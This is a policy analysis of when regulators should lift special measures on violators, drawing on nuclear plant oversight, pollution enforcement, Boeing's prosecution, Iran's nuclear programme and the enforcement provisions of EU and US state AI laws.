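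Varying the test in this way makes sense because a minor fault is only weak evidence about a plant's managers, while several serious ones suggest a problem throughout the organisation. It is also reasonable for the NRC to release plants from the lighter measures early, because its ordinary inspections are so extensive. In March 2026, the NRC (2026) put 90 of 95 reactors in its top category, including Waterford in Louisiana, which had resolved issues of low safety significance during 2025. Even these reactors each receive thousands of hours of inspection. Most American workplaces go years without an OSHA inspection, so early release from OSHA's programme would leave a violator almost unobserved.

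Under its manual, the NRC also rewards operators for finding their own faults. Since May 2026, a white finding that the operator identified no longer moves a plant out of the top category.

### Polluters under the Clean Air Act

None of these agencies has tested its release rule by randomly assigning violators to different rules. The most detailed field evidence on a related question concerns air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) labels some plants "high priority violators", inspects them more often and fines them more heavily.

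The working paper *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) begins with a Texas oil refinery. In 2011, a closed valve that should have been open caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals, and the refinery became a high priority violator. Because of this status, regulators doubled its fine for another small release in 2012. The refinery then made two investments, including substantial upgrades to its emissions monitoring, and returned to baseline scrutiny in 2013. Its high priority status ended after it corrected the cause, without a separate period of good conduct.

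Blundell and colleagues used data on almost all industrial plants in highly polluting industries from 2007 to 2013, with more than 2.3 million quarterly observations. They built a model in which a plant decides each quarter whether to invest in pollution control, knowing how regulators usually respond to its record. They used differences in enforcement between EPA regions and industries to help estimate what investments, fines, inspections and the status itself cost plants.

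In the simplest version of the model, high priority status costs a plant as much as a $10,900 fine each quarter, on top of any actual fines, and investing in pollution control costs as much as a $480,000 fine. The status alone would take eleven years to cost that much, so much of the pressure to invest must come from the larger fines that accompany it.

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) simulates a system in which every violator faces the same fines, whatever its status. The published version estimates that pollution damages would rise by 164% if total fines stayed constant, and that regulators would have to raise fines by 519% to keep damages at their current level. In the working paper, holding total fines constant also leads to nearly 23 times as many high priority violators and 120% more inspections. Making fines escalate more steeply than they do now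 has only a small effect.

This is good evidence that treating repeat violators more severely reduces pollution. However, the study compares escalation with no escalation and does not test whether the stricter treatment should be temporary or permanent. A permanent status could weaken a plant's reason to invest, as in Harrington's model. The 164% figure also comes from a model, not a trial, and depends on plants reacting to the new fines as the model predicts.

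The EPA's data also show more violations among high priority violators than among other plants. This is consistent with past violations predicting future ones, but inspectors visit these plants more often and so have more chances to find violations. The comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from the plants themselves.

### Whether to concentrate on frequent violators

*Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings* (Shimshack and Ward, 2018) shows that concentrating enforcement on the worst offenders can be a mistake, even if past violations predict future ones. The study used monthly records of pollution, inspections and fines at industrial plants regulated under the Clean Water Act. An additional unit of sanction deterred about ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at infrequent violators as when they aimed it at frequent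 ones.

Frequent violators responded more strongly to a given increase in the expected penalty, but carrying out the threat against them was costly. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 careful firms commit 10 violations a year and 100 careless firms commit 200. Raising the penalty by $1,000 per violation prevents one violation among the careful firms and two among the careless ones. The regulator must collect the extra $1,000 for each of the remaining 9 violations in the first group and 198 in the second. That comes to $9,000 in extra penalties per prevented violation among the careful firms and $99,000 among the careless ones.

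Shimshack and Ward assume the legal and political costs of a penalty grow in proportion to its size. They measured the effect of a small change from current practice, under which frequent violators already receive far harsher treatment. Their result therefore does not mean that regulators should treat everyone alike, and they do not claim it will hold in other settings.

This gives a regulator deciding when to release a violator a reason to compare what another year of pressure on that violator would achieve with what the same staff could achieve elsewhere. The reasoning suits offences that cause similar harm, happen often and are reported by the firms themselves, as is usual under the Clean Water Act. It works less well where one frequent violator could cause a disaster, because counting prevented violations would give that disaster the same weight as a minor spill.

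### Credit for promises and credit for results

Prosecutors face the same problem when they settle with a company. They often reduce its penalty in return for reforms that should prevent another offence, but nobody knows at the time whether the reforms will work. Jennings (2021), in *Follow-up Enforcement*, calls this the "clawback" approach, because the government gives the benefit first and can try to take it back later.

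Suppose a company that bribed foreign customs officers promises better training and tighter accounting controls, and prosecutors lower its fine. If the training proves useless, the company keeps the reduction unless it breaches the settlement and someone enforces it. Jennings argues that enforcement is rare because officials prefer new cases to checking on old ones. Revoking a settlement also usually means pursuing the full charges, which could hurt innocent employees and customers.

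In a 2019 analysis cited by Jennings, the advocacy group Public Citizen counted 38 companies that faced another criminal enforcement action after signing an agreement to defer or avoid prosecution. Only seven faced consequences for breaching the agreement. Repeat offenders accounted for 15% of the 535 such agreements that the Justice Department had made since 1992. These figures suggest that a signed promise of reform is not very reassuring, but they do not establish how well a first offence predicts a second, because they include no comparison with similar companies that had never offended.

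Jennings would give credit only for results. The enforcer and the company would agree on objectives. The company would look for the root causes of the offence and adjust its reforms as it learned what worked, and a final assessment would determine how much credit it had earned. In the invented case, the regulator would lift the cap after tests showed that the new reporting system caught false entries, not merely because the company had bought it.

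Giving a company credit for a clean record is better than rewarding its promises, but the record includes only detected offences. A company with no detected offences for two years may have reformed, or it may have been lucky or hidden its offences carefully. Assessors therefore need to run enough tests of the kind an unreformed company would probably fail, so that they don't give credit for reform they haven't measured.

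### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators grounded the model. The FAA lifted its grounding in November 2020, once Boeing had corrected a specific fault by redesigning the flight-control software involved in both crashes, and the agency had approved new pilot training.

The Justice Department took longer to act on the company's conduct. In January 2021, it charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, because two of its pilots had misled the agency about the software. The department agreed to defer prosecution for three years and then drop the charge if Boeing complied with the agreement, an arrangement this report calls a fixed term with conditions attached. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines, and to improve its programme for preventing fraud. It had to report on its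 progress, but the department did not appoint an independent monitor.

On 5 January 2024, two days before the term ended, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair, and nobody had recorded its removal.

The problem with the three years of probation was probably what they tested, rather than their length. The agreement dealt with fraud against regulators, but the panel came off because of poor control over factory work. Boeing had disclosed manufacturing defects in the 737 MAX in April and August 2023, but the agreement did not make release depend on production quality. After the accident, the FAA audited the production line for six weeks, and the New York Times reported that Boeing failed 33 of 89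 product audits. Its 63% pass rate was below the 70% of the unreliable firm in the example above, though the audits were too different from ordinary inspections for a close comparison.

A supporter of letting sanctions lapse on correction could reply that the two failures were unrelated, and that a company should not stay under sanctions for one fault because it might commit a different one. This would be convincing if two pilots alone had caused the first failure, as the Justice Department suggested in 2021 when it described the misconduct as neither pervasive nor the work of senior management. It is less convincing if pressure to deliver aircraft quickly and cheaply caused both failures. A narrow probation could not show which explanation was correct.

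The Justice Department still had six months after the agreement's term ended to decide whether Boeing had complied. In May 2024, it concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to build an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing disagreed, but in July it agreed to plead guilty and accept three years of probation with an independent monitor. Federal judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December, objecting to the terms for selecting the monitor and to the court's limited role in supervising the company.

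In May 2025, the Justice Department agreed to drop the case instead. Boeing promised to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including $455 million for compliance, safety and quality, and to hire a compliance consultant in place of the monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He criticised the agreement for failing to secure the accountability needed for public safety, but held that he had no power to block it. Boeing therefore avoided prosecution by promising reform again, after breaching an earlier promise. This is close to what Jennings would predict, particularly for a company that employs so many people and supplies the American military.

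In January 2024, the FAA capped production of Boeing's 737 MAX at 38 aircraft a month. The cap had no end date and would stay until the agency was satisfied that Boeing had resolved its quality problems. The FAA tracked six indicators of factory performance, including the hours workers spent redoing faulty work. In October 2025, after reviewing the production lines, it raised the limit to 42 and kept its inspectors in the factories.

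Boeing built fewer than 38 aircraft a month for much of 2024, partly because of a strike, so the cap did not always restrict production. But raising the limit in small steps is a sensible way to address the worry about conduct under special measures. Pressure to build faster may have contributed to the original failures, and the FAA can see how the factory copes with slightly more pressure before raising the limit again.

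## Capability that remains after correction

Probation tests whether a violator is likely to break the rules again, but not how quickly it could do so, which matters more for some violations. For example, a state that has secretly built centrifuges can surrender every machine and still employ the engineers who know how to build them.

The strongest argument for restrictions that outlast correction is that some violations leave the violator with knowledge, equipment or a lead over its rivals that correction does not remove. Once the violator returns to ordinary standards, inspectors treat it like an actor that never broke the rule, although it could commit another violation and do serious harm much sooner. On this view, special measures should last as long as the advantage does, which could be decades.

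The argument applies even to an honest violator. A government may be sincere when it gives up a weapons programme, but its engineers will still be available to later governments.

### What correction can take back

The argument is weakest for equipment and material, because an enforcement body can require the violator to surrender them as part of the correction. Libya had bought much of its weapons programme from abroad, so it kept fairly little expertise after it gave up the equipment. Other governments soon treated it as an ordinary customer. Goldschmidt notes that in July 2007 France signed a memorandum that envisaged French reactors for a Libyan desalination plant.

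The 1994 freeze let North Korea keep its nuclear equipment, which *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Goldschmidt, 2006) describes as a basic flaw. North Korea stored its spent fuel, which contained weapons-grade plutonium, and kept the plant for separating the plutonium ready to restart. American negotiators saw the problem but could not persuade North Korea to send the fuel away. After leaving the NPT, North Korea processed about 8,000 fuel assemblies, and in 2004 it declared that it had nuclear weapons.

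Knowledge is harder to remove, although it can fade. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that weapon design depends partly on skills people learn from each other, and that a country could lose these skills if a generation of designers retired without successors. The loss would take a long time, and documents and working machines would slow it further.

In the invented case, the company has deleted the model, but its engineers still know which methods worked in the illegal training run. That knowledge gives the company a lead over its competitors, which is a reason for the cap. If competitors lawfully learn the same things within two years, that reason no longer applies. Retained capability therefore supports a restriction that lasts until competitors catch up, and a permanent one only if they never do.

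### When others hold the same capability lawfully

Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil enrich uranium lawfully, and each could probably build a bomb sooner than most former violators. If capability alone justified special measures, these countries would need them too. Few people propose this, because none of the four has a recent record of hiding nuclear work from inspectors. Justifying special measures for a former violator therefore also requires some reason to think it is more likely than these countries to misuse what it knows.

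A defender can reply that inspectors watched these countries build their plants and know roughly what they have. A violator built some of its capability in secret, so inspectors may not know how many machines it made or how far its designers got. This is a good reason for closer inspection, at least until inspectors have reconstructed the programme, but a weaker reason for banning an activity that other states are allowed to carry out.

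South Korea also kept its expertise in laser enrichment when it returned to ordinary standards. It already had a large nuclear industry, so the secret experiments added little to its capability. The argument is stronger where the violation created most of the capability.

### Whether inspection can offset a head start

Suppose a state starting from nothing would need 60 months to build a bomb in secret, while a former violator would need 12. Inspectors have a 5% chance each month of discovering secret work in either state. The newcomer has a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of finishing undiscovered, and the former violator has a 54% chance (0.95¹²). For the two to pose the same risk, the former violator would have to be about one-twelfth as likely to try.

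Better inspection can close this gap. If inspectors had a 23% chance each month of discovering secret work in the former violator, it too would have only a 4.6% chance of finishing that work. The former violator would have to give inspectors more access than the newcomer must, so the two would still be treated unequally, but it could run the same peaceful facilities as anyone else.

However, discovery is useful only if other governments have time to react. If they need six months to respond, inspectors must discover the former violator's work in its first six months. Matching the newcomer's risk would then require a 37% chance of discovery each month. If governments need a year, no amount of inspection is enough, because the bomb would be finished before they could act.

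Limits on equipment and material can help because a state with fewer centrifuges and less enriched uranium needs more time to produce the material for a bomb. Inspectors and governments can use that time to respond. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran combined limits with inspections for this reason.

### Iran's first finding of non-compliance

In August 2002, an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran had built nuclear facilities without telling the IAEA. Inspectors then uncovered years of undeclared work. In October 2003, Iran promised France, Germany and the United Kingdom that it would suspend uranium enrichment and cooperate with the inspectors, and the IAEA Board held off reporting Iran to the Security Council. Iran resumed converting uranium for enrichment in August 2005. On 24 September 2005, the Board found Iran in non-compliance.

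According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a report for the US Congress, the Board then asked Iran to give inspectors more access, suspend all enrichment-related work, reconsider a reactor that could produce plutonium, and ratify its additional protocol. International law did not require any of these steps at the time. After the Board reported the case to the Security Council, the Council made the suspension binding in July 2006 and imposed sanctions in four further resolutions between 2006 and 2010.

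These demands went well beyond correcting the failures cited in the finding. By June 2008, Iran had resolved most of the IAEA's questions about its past work, apart from possible research on weapons. But it was still enriching uranium, which the NPT allows other members to do under inspection, and the sanctions continued. The Council was trying to restrict what Iran could do in the future as well as make it explain its past.

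Goldschmidt's *Dealing Preventively with Non-Compliance* (2008) points out that in November 2003 Iran had no operating centrifuge plant at Natanz, its main enrichment site. Despite the UN Security Council's demands, Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by the time it negotiated limits on them.

### The 2015 deal and its end dates

In July 2015, Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), took effect on 16 January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps. Iran had cut its installed centrifuges to about 6,100, reduced its enriched uranium from about 10 tonnes to 300 kilograms, and disabled the core of the plutonium-producing reactor.

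Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope that can fuel a bomb. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3% to 5%, and weapons use about 90%. The table lists the main limits and when they were due to end.

| Limit or duty | Planned end |
|---|---|
| UN restrictions on Iran's trade in conventional arms | October 2020 |
| UN restrictions related to ballistic missiles | October 2023, or earlier with the broader conclusion |
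| At most 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to at most 3.67%, with at most 300 kilograms in stock | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge parts | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | January 2041 |
| Ban on certain work useful for designing a bomb | None |

The deal thus set several fixed terms and a few permanent duties. In its preamble, the parties agreed that successful implementation would lead them to treat Iran's programme "in the same manner as that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state" in the NPT. People who argue from retained capability oppose this equal treatment. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran deal analysis* objected that the deal also set a bad example, because countries that had given up enrichment, such as the United Arab Emirates, would have a reason to demand the right to enrich.

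### Closing the inquiry into weapons work

Iran and the IAEA also agreed on a road map for settling the remaining questions about past nuclear weapons work, which Iran had always denied. Iran completed the steps on schedule, and in its final assessment in December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a bomb before the end of 2003 and had done some further work afterwards. It found no credible signs of such work after 2009.

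On 15 December 2015, the Board voted to close its consideration of these issues. Iran had to complete the steps in the road map first, but its answers did not have to satisfy the inspectors on every point. This was a sensible compromise if the deal's limits could contain Iran whatever it had learned. It also meant that nobody outside Iran knew exactly how much expertise would remain when the limits expired.

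In April 2018, Israel announced that it had taken a large archive of nuclear weapons research from a warehouse in Tehran. Iran had apparently preserved its knowledge in written records as well as in its scientists' memories. IAEA inspectors later found particles of processed uranium at three locations that Iran had never declared, which led to a new inquiry.

### An early exit through the broader conclusion

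On the deal's Transition Day, the UN would lift its missile restrictions, the European Union would end its remaining nuclear sanctions, and Iran would seek ratification of its additional protocol. According to Arent Fox's *Iran Nuclear Timeline* (2018), that day would come eight years after the deal's adoption or when the IAEA reached the broader conclusion, whichever was earlier. In *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the deal, the Security Council asked the IAEA's director general to report that conclusion as soon as the agency reached it.

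These measures would therefore end early if inspectors found nothing wrong, and would end in October 2023 even if inspectors could not finish their work. The UN missile restrictions expired on schedule although the IAEA had not drawn the broader conclusion, but the European parties kept their own sanctions in place.

If the rule had said "later" instead of "earlier", Iran would have had to wait until at least eight years had passed and the inspectors were satisfied. This would fit the argument from retained capability better, but Iran could have waited indefinitely for a conclusion that the IAEA has taken years to reach even in friendly states.

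### The deal breaks down

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Official reports indicated that Iran kept to its limits until July 2019, when it began to exceed them openly. In February 2021, it stopped applying its additional protocol, and the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. By April, Iran was enriching uranium to 60%.

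Iran's nuclear program is good evidence that temporary limits leave a capability in place. In less than two years, Iran went from keeping to the 2015 nuclear deal's 3.67% limit on uranium enrichment to enriching uranium to 60%. In July 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that Iran was probably one or two weeks from being able to produce enough material for a weapon, compared with at least a year under the deal. But none of the limits on enrichment had expired when Iran broke them, so later end dates would not have prevented the violations.

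### The second finding

On 12 June 2025, the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate with the inquiry into the uranium particles was non-compliance. Iran had given a possible explanation for the particles at one of the three locations but not at the other two. According to the director general, Iran had also tried to sanitise the locations.

The Board asked Iran to explain the particles, say where the material or contaminated equipment was now, and give inspectors access to the places and documents they needed. The four Western governments behind the resolution called it a final opportunity and hoped that the Board could soon find that Iran had remedied the breach. Formally, therefore, Iran could end the matter by correcting the breach.

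A state can also undo a correction. In a related dispute, IAEA inspectors had found a discrepancy in Iran's uranium accounts. Iran gave them corrected figures in February 2024, so the agency considered the problem rectified. Iran withdrew those figures in October, and the agency reopened the matter.

Israel attacked Iran the day after the finding, and the United States joined about a week later. They bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Israel also killed several nuclear scientists. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

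### Automatic reimposition

Normally, any permanent member of the Security Council can veto new sanctions. The negotiators of the 2015 deal wanted a way to restore the old UN sanctions on Iran that Russia or China could not block, so they reversed the vote. This mechanism, known as snapback, had four steps:

1. A party to the deal notifies the Council of a significant failure to perform it.
2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
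3. Any permanent member can veto that resolution.
4. If the Council does not adopt it, the old sanctions return.

The United States tried to use the snapback mechanism to restore UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, but most Security Council members held that it had lost the right to do so when it left the nuclear deal. France, Germany and the United Kingdom invoked the mechanism on 28 August 2025. The Council failed to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted on 19 September, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for more time failed a week later. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

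Even automatic reimposition thus depended on governments choosing to start it. The three European governments might have waited longer if the mechanism had not been due to expire on 18 October 2025. They had offered to postpone the expiry for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

China, Iran and Russia reject the result, arguing that the European governments had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for resolving disputes. Iran told the IAEA in June 2026 that the old resolutions no longer bound it. Reversing the vote prevented a veto, but it could not make Russia and China enforce the sanctions.

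Automatic reimposition can make it safer to lift sanctions early, because mistakes are easier to reverse, but its value depends on how quickly it works. Reimposing sanctions on Iran took 30 days after notification, longer than the one or two weeks Blinken had estimated Iran would need to make material for a bomb. It also did not give inspectors back the knowledge they had lost. Iran and the IAEA agreed in September 2025 on how inspections would resume, but Iran ended the agreement in November, after the IAEA's Board demanded that it comply with the restored resolutions.

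### The position in late 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped almost all of its remaining inspections. On 9 September, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely.

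The IAEA reported on 13 November that it still could not verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, or 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, 2026). By an IAEA yardstick, the 60% material would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The bombing may have destroyed some of it, but the agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

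Iran's foreign minister says its uranium is under rubble, and the American director of national intelligence testified in March that Iran had not resumed enrichment. Bombing is among the most drastic ways governments have tried to remove a capability. It seems to have destroyed much of the equipment, but it left at least some of the material and presumably most of the knowledge. It also ended the inspections that could have shown what remained.

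Western governments want Iran to readmit inspectors immediately. Iran, Russia and China say inspections can fully resume only after the attacks and threats end and Iran receives credible guarantees against new ones, as reported in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). The IAEA's director general has suggested gradual steps. Iran cannot complete the correction that the Board demanded in 2025 without granting access that it now refuses.

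### Whether the deal should have had end dates

The main argument for the end dates is that Iran would not have signed without them. Negotiators had already agreed in the interim deal of November 2013, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*, that the final limits would apply "for a period to be agreed upon". The Council had demanded an open-ended suspension since 2006, and Iran had responded by installing thousands of centrifuges, about two-thirds of which it removed under the limits with end dates.

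End dates also give violators an incentive to comply, as the prospect of release did in Harrington's model. A government that expects to be treated normally in 15 years has a reason to keep its record clean until then.

The argument against the end dates is that they had no connection to the danger. From January 2031, Iran could have enriched as much uranium as it liked, under inspection. Its engineers would have had 15 more years of experience, including research on faster centrifuges, which the deal restricted but did not forbid. Even if Iran had obeyed every rule, it would have been closer to a bomb than in 2016. Trump made a version of this argument when he withdrew from the deal, so the end dates probably made the deal harder to defend in Washington.

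The case for accepting the end dates in 2015 is still stronger than the case against. Permanent limits were not on offer, and the realistic alternative was an Iranian programme that kept growing under sanctions. The deal secured about three years of compliance and far better inspections than Iran allows today. Nobody knows how well it would have dealt with Iran's capability after 2031, because it collapsed before then.

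This justifies having end dates more than the particular dates chosen. The negotiators could have tried to make the limits on enrichment depend on inspectors' findings, perhaps with a 15-year minimum followed by a review. Iran might have refused for fear that a hostile government would use the review to prolong the limits indefinitely. Iraq's experience in the 1990s made that fear reasonable.

### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

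Goldschmidt proposed to settle the consequences of a violation before anyone knew who the next violator would be. In 2006, he called on the Security Council to adopt a standing resolution with three measures that would follow automatically from any IAEA finding of non-compliance:

- Inspectors would get wider access until the IAEA concluded that the state's declarations were correct and complete and that it had no undeclared nuclear material or activities.
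- The state would have 60 days to sign a second safeguards agreement that would survive its withdrawal from the NPT.
- The Council would suspend the state's right to enrich uranium or separate plutonium for ten years, and could renew the suspension for further periods of ten years.

His 2008 paper contains drafts of the resolution and a Temporary Complementary Protocol, which would give inspectors more power than the additional protocol does. The state would have to give them access to locations, people and documents within 24 hours of a request. They could record interviews, remove original documents for forensic tests and open a permanent office in the country. The state would also have to describe the relevant nuclear research it has done since joining the NPT.

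Goldschmidt based these powers on problems that inspectors had met in Iran. In February 2003, they asked to visit a workshop at the Kalaye Electric company, where they suspected enrichment work. Iran claimed at one point that it had no keys to one of the buildings. It gave full access in May but allowed sampling only in August, after considerable changes to the premises. Under the protocol, such a delay would be reported to the Board at once.

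If the state still did not cooperate, the Council would suspend its enrichment and plutonium work. If it defied that order, all other states would have to stop military cooperation with it. Under this version, a violator that cooperated would keep its peaceful nuclear industry, and any suspension would last until the IAEA was satisfied rather than for a fixed ten years. This seems fairer than the 2006 version, which would have suspended a state's rights however well it cooperated.

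Goldschmidt gives two slightly different descriptions of how the protocol would end. The draft resolution would require the IAEA to conclude that the state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities, while the protocol itself would require the Board to confirm that the state had resolved the original issues and any that arose during the inspections. A state could meet the second standard sooner, because it would need to settle only the questions inspectors had raised.

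### The part that would last

A safeguards agreement that survives withdrawal from the NPT deals most directly with retained capability. A state's normal safeguards agreement ends when it leaves the treaty, which any member can do with three months' notice. North Korea left and turned equipment and material it had held as a member into a weapons programme. Goldschmidt proposed using an older type of agreement, which keeps nuclear material under inspection until the IAEA decides that inspection is no longer needed.

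The proposal combines temporary and lasting measures. The extra access would end with wider clearance, but the second agreement would stay in force after the state had returned to ordinary inspections. That agreement would add little burden for a state that stays in the NPT, because inspectors would already be checking the same facilities, and it would matter mainly if the state tried to leave.

This answers the argument from retained capability better than a permanent ban on enrichment would, because it places a lasting burden on the violator only when its head start is most dangerous. Goldschmidt has also recommended requiring a state that announces its withdrawal after a finding to surrender the materials and equipment it received under its safeguards agreements.

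An agreement cannot keep inspectors in a country whose government expels them, although it would make the expulsion a clear breach. It covers facilities and material but not scientists' knowledge. It also does little about a state that shuts inspectors out while staying in the NPT, as Iran has done since 2025.

### Why the Council has not adopted it

The Security Council has never adopted the standing resolution, and its members do not seem to have explained why in public. Goldschmidt's papers suggest likely reasons. He admitted that it might seem "quixotic" to ask for stronger powers when many states had not even accepted the additional protocol. He also observed that violators count on at least one of the five permanent members to protect them. China, for example, had sent North Korea replacement fuel oil and threatened to veto any Council resolution against it. A standing resolution would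 require the permanent members to give up in advance their ability to protect friendly states in this way.

The draft states that the Council "shall forthwith adopt" a specific resolution after each finding, but that resolution would still need a vote, and a permanent member could presumably veto it. The snapback mechanism avoided this problem by requiring a vote to stop the sanctions rather than to start them. Russia and China accepted that mechanism in 2015 only for Iran and only for ten years. Since they now reject its use against Iran, they are unlikely to accept it for every future violator.

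Automatic consequences could also make the IAEA Board less willing to find states in non-compliance. The Board avoided findings against South Korea and Egypt even though a finding would have had no automatic consequences. Goldschmidt expected the opposite, and thought that with the resolution in place, the Board would most likely have reported Iran in November 2003 instead of February 2006, because Iran could not have used its cooperation to bargain. His 2008 draft reduces the problem somewhat, since the extra inspections would begin only if the IAEA asked for them.

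One part of the plan could go ahead without the Council. Goldschmidt suggested that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, sell only to facilities covered by safeguards that remain in force after withdrawal. The group decides by consensus, so a single member could still block the rule. The rule also would not cover centrifuges that a state builds itself, as Iran does.

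## What AI laws and treaty proposals say about ending restrictions

Negotiators attached an end date or condition to most of the limits on Iran. AI laws and treaty proposals list the measures an enforcement body may impose on a violator, sometimes in great detail, but rarely specify when those measures must end.

If a law or treaty does not say when a restriction ends, whoever has the power to lift it can still decide to do so. That may be one regulator in Brussels or two rival governments that have to agree.

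### Europe's powers over AI models

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, without forbidding large training runs. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and the model's provider (the company that puts it on the market) then has extra duties to assess and reduce the risks.

The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, request three kinds of measures from a provider:

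- steps to comply with ordinary duties, such as documenting the model
- steps to reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

These requests are binding in practice, because a provider that ignores one faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

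A request to comply or to reduce a risk is fulfilled once the provider does so, but Article 93 contains no rule for ending a restriction or a withdrawal. The Commission may request one only where it is "necessary and appropriate", so a provider could argue that a restriction must end when it is no longer necessary, and could presumably ask the EU's courts to review a refusal to lift it. Under this argument, the restriction would depend on the danger rather than on whether a fault had been corrected. That fits the article reasonably well, because the Commission can request a restriction without first finding non-compliance.

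A provider can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission may then make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Nobody knows at that point whether the commitments will work. Jennings found the same weakness in American settlements with companies.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) deals with part of this weakness. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, and it governs proceedings that may end in a fine. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it has to close the proceedings with a formal decision. It can reopen them later, including when:

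- the measures it requested turn out not to work
- the provider breaks its binding commitments
- the closing decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information
- the systemic risks from the model change significantly

This lets the Commission reimpose sanctions through a new decision, on broad grounds. Because of the rule on incomplete information, a provider gains little by correcting one fault and hiding another. The rule on changed risks goes further by letting the Commission act again against a provider that has kept every promise. However, closing the proceedings only ends the threat of a fine, and the regulation does not require the Commission to lift a restriction at the same time.

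The Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has broken the law. The clause allowing these measures sets no time limit on them. EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, both require interim measures to run for a specified period that the Commission may renew. The AI regulation would be fairer with the same requirement, because without it a provider under suspicion could face a longer ban than a proven violator.

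Ending a violator's restrictions early is less risky in the EU than in most places, because the Commission can examine a model closely without first finding that anyone broke the rules. When it evaluates a model, it can demand the source code, the model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and any access that the provider's own employees have. These powers are part of the ordinary rules, so they remain after special measures end.

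### Europe's powers over AI products

Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave the Commission's AI Office new powers over AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. According to PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, officials can enter premises, copy records and seal rooms during an inspection. They can also charge a company that broke the rules for the full cost of supervising it.

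The AI Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company takes corrective action or honours its commitments. A company that takes in €100 million a day could owe €5 million for each day it delays. This is the clearest example in any AI law of a sanction that lapses on correction, and it works like the daily fines for contempt of court in *Bagwell*.

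Companies also learn in advance what they have to correct. Under *Article 75c*, the AI Office must send a company its preliminary findings before it declares the company non-compliant, and must explain which measures would address them. The United States never gave Iraq a list of required corrections that it could rely on.

A company's commitments can also close these cases. *Article 75b*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, lets the AI Office reopen a case after a material change in the facts, a broken commitment or misleading information. The commitments have no end date, but the AI Office may reopen a case "upon request", and the article does not limit who can ask. A company could therefore cite changed facts to seek release from a commitment that no longer makes sense, though the article does not entitle it to that release.

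### Fines in California and New York

The question of when to end restrictions mostly doesn't arise under American state laws, because they impose financial penalties rather than lasting restrictions. SB 53 allows California's attorney general to seek up to $1 million for each violation, for example when a large developer makes a false statement about its risks or breaks its own published safety rules. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A first violation thus triples the maximum penalty for the next, but it doesn't lead to caps or inspections at the company's data centres.

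SB 53 provides for injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, but only to protect employees from retaliation for reporting a risk. The attorney general could perhaps get a broader one under California's general law against unlawful business practices. An earlier, stronger bill, SB 1047, would have let the attorney general seek injunctions against developers directly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

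A dispute over OpenAI shows how few restrictions these laws impose that could later be lifted. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI promises to assign each new model risk tiers for four dangers, including loss of human control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI then released at least three models without publishing any tiers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI says it is "confident" in its compliance. OpenAI did assess its models under a different internal framework, but the Midas Project points out that the internal framework does not cover loss of control.

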